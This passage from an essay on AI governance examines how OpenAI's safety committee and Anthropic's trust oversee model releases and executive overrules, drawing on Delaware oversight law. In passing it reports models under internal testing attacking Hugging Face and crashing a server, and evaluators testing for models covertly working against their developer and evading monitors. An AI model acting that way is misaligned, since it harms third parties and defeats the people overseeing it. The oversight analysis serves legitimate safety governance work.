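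The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the change. Several of them bear directly on an overrule:

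- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board and can require measures to reduce risk, including a halt to a model's release.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
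- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The rule about the mission limits which reasons for an overrule the corporation's directors may accept. If a chief executive told them the company needed the revenue from a launch, they would have to disregard that reason. She could still argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals to make AI benefit humanity. That is a claim about the mission, and it would often support the same launch. The rule binds directors, but it is less clear whether it binds an executive who makes a release decision under the Preparedness Framework.

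OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its right of approval, so outsiders don't know how the right works. If the company needs the committee's approval before every launch, a launch has to wait until the directors respond. If the committee only has a right to object, the launch goes ahead unless the directors hear about it in time and object. The contract may also define "safety and security" narrowly. A model that exceeds its instructions while tidying a customer's files might fall outside the definition, although the same fault could be dangerous in a model that can break into computers.

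The Preparedness Framework lets "the Board" reverse a decision, but OpenAI wrote it before the restructuring and now has two boards, so it is unclear which one holds that power. Not For Private Gain also noted that the framework doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

A power to halt releases also comes too late to prevent some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and they had not got there through a launch decision. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, so it could ask to be told of objections at both reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026, one before internal use and one before public release. But the public terms expressly allow it to halt only the release.

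### Directors who can judge, and who advises them

Some SSC members can follow a technical dispute. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) suggested that Kolter may have one of the most important roles in the technology industry. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He still advises the government and, in that role, will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI.

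Christiano is unlikely to approve launches without scrutiny. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. But he was encouraged by how seriously his fellow committee members took the problem, and wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

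The two boards overlap almost completely, which weakens the nonprofit's independence. Before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the one director who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second such director within a year. Christiano seems to satisfy that promise, because he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are substantial OpenAI customers. Customers may have more to lose than most from an unsafe model, so they won't necessarily be lenient, but they may also want the next model as soon as possible.

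The SSC's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation was the part that "ensures safety". If the committee wants a second opinion on an overrule, it may have to ask people who work for the chief executive. Even three engineers employed by the nonprofit and allowed to run their own tests would make a large difference. The corporation has promised to supply reasonable staff, so the committee could ask for these engineers without changing the rules.

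### What the committee has done

The best evidence of the SSC's work is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, as Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he also said it had caused other delays by asking for more data "prior to final review" and had met no pushback.

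Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, whether or not the framework guarantees it. It also shows that OpenAI has delayed models at the committee's request. But he didn't say which models or what worried the committee, and OpenAI has published neither decision. The SAG may have recommended release in both cases, and the committee was more cautious. Or the SAG may have asked for a delay, and the committee backed it against an executive. Only the second explanation would show that the committee can review an overrule. The lack of pushback is reassuring, though it could also mean that the committee hasn't yet asked OpenAI to give up much.

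The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 does not settle this question either. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described it as OpenAI's decision, which either Leadership or the committee could have made. OpenAI could publish the date of each formal request, the model's name and a one-sentence reason without helping an attacker.

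### What directors knew before November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it, but some of its members complained that they knew too little to oversee him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto reported that this hadn't surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. She attributed his dismissal to a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour, and not to any single act. (The disputed accounts of what he told directors about safety approvals for new features belong to the same period.)

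After the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the directors could have dismissed him for reasons unrelated to safety or security and still have been poorly informed.

Altman defended himself in court as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury's verdict for OpenAI, which Musk planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), didn't settle how well Altman had informed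 his board.

ChatGPT is a weaker example than it sounds, because a sensible rule might not have required the board to approve it. OpenAI built it on a family of models that developers could already use, and few people at the company expected it to become famous. But Toner's complaint was that directors heard of things when the chief executive chose to tell them, and that arrangement would work no better for a dangerous model. Her complaint is the strongest argument for having the SAG's chair notify the board directly.

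### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, wrote an open letter to the company's directors, SSC, SAG and Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor the reasoning of advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that they also called for safety audits by independent bodies, and that an OpenAI spokesperson fully agreed with their recommendations.

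OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. On 9 October OpenAI stated that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express, the researchers denied mishandling information outside established procedures or leaking details of OpenAI's models to the news site The Information. Wang said OpenAI had blamed her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that she had reported her mistake at once.

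OpenAI has published little of its evidence, so an outsider can't tell who is right. A company may properly dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even one who has also raised good safety concerns. But directors without their own staff rely on contacts like Korbak's and Balesni's to test what management tells them. Korbak had been talking to outside safety evaluators, and Balesni, according to the letter, had coordinated with board members and executives and received their support. If the researchers are right that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, the SSC may lose some of its best information, even if every dismissal was justified.

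The committee could limit that damage by telling staff that they may always bring a safety objection to its members, and by reviewing the dismissal of any employee who has recently done so. It would have to examine the evidence directly, because a summary from the managers who dismissed the employee would not reassure anyone.

### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that the company described publicly in 2023, has influence over the board but no direct say over releases. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

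The trustees can't stop a model by themselves. If they disliked an overrule, they could question the directors they had elected and replace them if necessary, but that would probably take longer than a launch. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees have the most influence before any dispute, when they choose directors who will ask hard questions.

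Anthropic's 2024 safety policy provided for better notice to the board than OpenAI's framework. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to proceed with a model, but they promised to share their decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead, along with the report on the model's capabilities and any internal and external feedback. Version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026, so whether the promise still applies has to be checked against the current text.

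The ideal arrangement would combine OpenAI's committee, which has a clearer power to stop a release, with Anthropic's 2024 rule, under which directors would be told of a decision in time to use whatever power they had. Neither company has published an example of its directors reversing an executive who had overruled safety experts.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware directors have a legal duty to oversee the company. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, set out this duty in *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for getting information to them, or if they have one and consciously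 ignore the information they receive. Either way, a plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied the test to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results for years. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that its managers had handled safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream and that the directors therefore had to try in good faith to monitor it themselves.

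The 2021 Boeing ruling followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors didn't discuss it regularly and that managers decided for themselves what to tell the board. They also alleged that after the first crash the board treated the disaster largely as a public relations problem. The Court of Chancery allowed claims to proceed that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it had ignored a warning. The court called the first crash a red flag, a sign that directors could not in good faith ignore. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

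A developer's board would therefore be unwise to leave model safety entirely to managers. The SSC probably protects OpenAI's directors from the claim that they had no system at all. But Blue Bell's managers had plenty of information that never reached the board. If a developer's safety committee never heard when the chief executive overruled her experts, a plaintiff could argue that the committee existed mainly on paper.

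An overrule isn't automatically a red flag. Frameworks like OpenAI's permit it, and courts have been reluctant to use the oversight duty against directors who merely accept a business risk. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors should have foreseen the losses from risky mortgages. Directors face much greater legal risk if an objection suggests that the company is breaking the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a director who reads that a model fails a framework requirement has learned of a possible violation, and not just of a risk, as with a comment that safeguards "could be stronger."

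The events before the Hugging Face attack show why it matters what a board is told. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about these incidents. A plaintiff would ask what its members did in response or, if they hadn't heard, why two such incidents weren't considered serious enough to report. The attack is plainly a red flag for future tests, and OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

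Executives have a similar duty. In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must oversee the areas they are responsible for and report red flags to the people above them. A chief executive who hid an overrule from her board could breach this duty even if she had the authority to make the decision.

### Bad judgement and bad faith

A written overrule gives directors what they need to do their job, and also proves that they had it. If the model later causes a disaster, they can't claim that nobody warned them. Stockholders have a right to inspect certain corporate records before they sue, and since Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, it has centred on minutes and other formal board papers. A record that the board considered before a launch is therefore easier to obtain than an executive's emails. (OpenAI's stockholders may have more trouble, because the SSC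 belongs to the nonprofit and they own shares in the corporation.)

Directors might conclude that they are safer not knowing, but *Marchand* removes much of the benefit of ignorance, since Blue Bell's directors got into trouble because they had no way to find out. The record also protects directors who take it seriously. Three of Calder's directors might treat hers like this:

- One reads the record, asks why 500 requests were enough, gets a reasonable answer and lets the launch proceed. Criminals then use the model to attack a hospital.
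- Another skims it between meetings and raises no objection.
- The third sees that the model fails the framework's requirement, knows that the framework is legally binding, and says nothing because he plans to sell shares after the launch.

The director who asked the question may have judged badly, but a court would be very unlikely to hold her liable for an honest decision based on adequate information. The director who skimmed the record was careless, but corporate charters usually protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, even when it is serious. Only the director who kept quiet about a known violation clearly acted in bad faith, and a charter can't protect directors from damages for that.

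Boards thus have a good legal reason to set up a reporting system but a much weaker one to use it well. A committee can avoid liability and still approve nearly everything. The people most at risk from a dangerous model can't rely on these claims either, because the claims belong to the company. Stockholders usually sue on its behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to the hospital's patients. The nonprofit has no stockholders, so enforcing the duties of the SSC's members falls mainly to the attorneys general.

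### Part-time directors and frequent releases

It is fair to doubt that any board committee could keep up with model releases. Directors have other jobs and rely on management for information. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever. A committee that tried to repeat every safety review would either delay every release or approve files it hadn't read. It might also give the chief executive an excuse after an accident, because she could say the board had agreed with her.

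Review by exception would keep the committee's workload manageable. The committee would read the full record only when an executive had rejected the SAG's advice or released a model without it, and would rely on short summaries otherwise. Suppose the committee has five members who can each spare two days a month, for a total of 120 days a year. If each member needs a day and a half to study a release, 26 releases a year would take 195 days, while three overrules would take 22.5. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to make review by exception impossible.

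Its weakness is that somebody has to report the exception. An executive who accepts most of the SAG's conditions but drops the important one may not regard that as an overrule, and one who bypasses the group has no objection from it to send to the committee. The SAG's chair should therefore report exceptions to the committee as well. The committee could also check a few ordinary releases at random. In the example, four random checks would take another 30 days and have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a single overrule hidden among the other 23 releases, but an executive who hid several would run a real risk of discovery.

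When deadlines are short, OpenAI could instead let the SSC's chair pause a disputed launch for five working days without calling a meeting. The chair would only have to show that the committee needed an answer it didn't yet have, not that the executive was wrong. The pause would rarely be as disruptive as a full veto, and it would make executives more likely to send the record early.

Directors may still defer to the chief executive after reading everything, much as the FDA's commissioner deferred to Janet Woodcock over eteplirsen. Deferring is reasonable when they have no evidence that the chief executive is wrong, but less so if they had no one to look for it. Review by exception still seems well worth having, though a committee without its own technical staff will mostly catch overrules that are poorly explained and could easily miss a well-explained one based on bad data.

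### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Directors might get independent help from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

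For OpenAI, the promise of a board committee adds little, because the SSC already exists and has stronger powers under the agreements with the attorneys general. At a company without one, it could be an improvement. But a committee that hears one presentation a year and can't stop a launch would still fulfill the promise, so the value of the promise depends on what the company lets the committee see and do.

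An outside auditor could do checks that directors can't easily do themselves, such as comparing the SAG's recommendations with the launches that followed, confirming that notices reached the committee before release, and looking for models that never went to the SAG. These checks would help with the main weakness of review by exception. An auditor who visits once a year would find a hidden overrule too late to stop that release, but the prospect of an audit might deter management from hiding another. The auditor should report to the directors, because if management chose and paid the auditor, the committee would be relying on management again.

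The developers also promised to let outside experts work inside their companies. Anthropic made the pledge first, and Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would match it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the four organisations would get access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord.

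thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, which he understood as access equal to an employee's. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company and whether monitors would notice if they did, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

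These terms are decent for public research, but they weren't designed for reviewing an overrule. The evaluators study models and safeguards, while a board reviewing an overrule has to decide whether an executive answered an objection well. An employee might tell Apollo that Leadership had rejected the SAG's advice, and Apollo might have no way to publish that.

Evaluators could still help directors despite the restriction on publishing, because the SSC can receive confidential information. OpenAI could let the committee question evaluators directly and see their unredacted findings. Someone who has spent three months with a company's monitoring systems could tell a director within a day or two whether an objection about monitoring was sound, while an outsider who started work on the day of the overrule would probably still lack access to those systems when the model launched.
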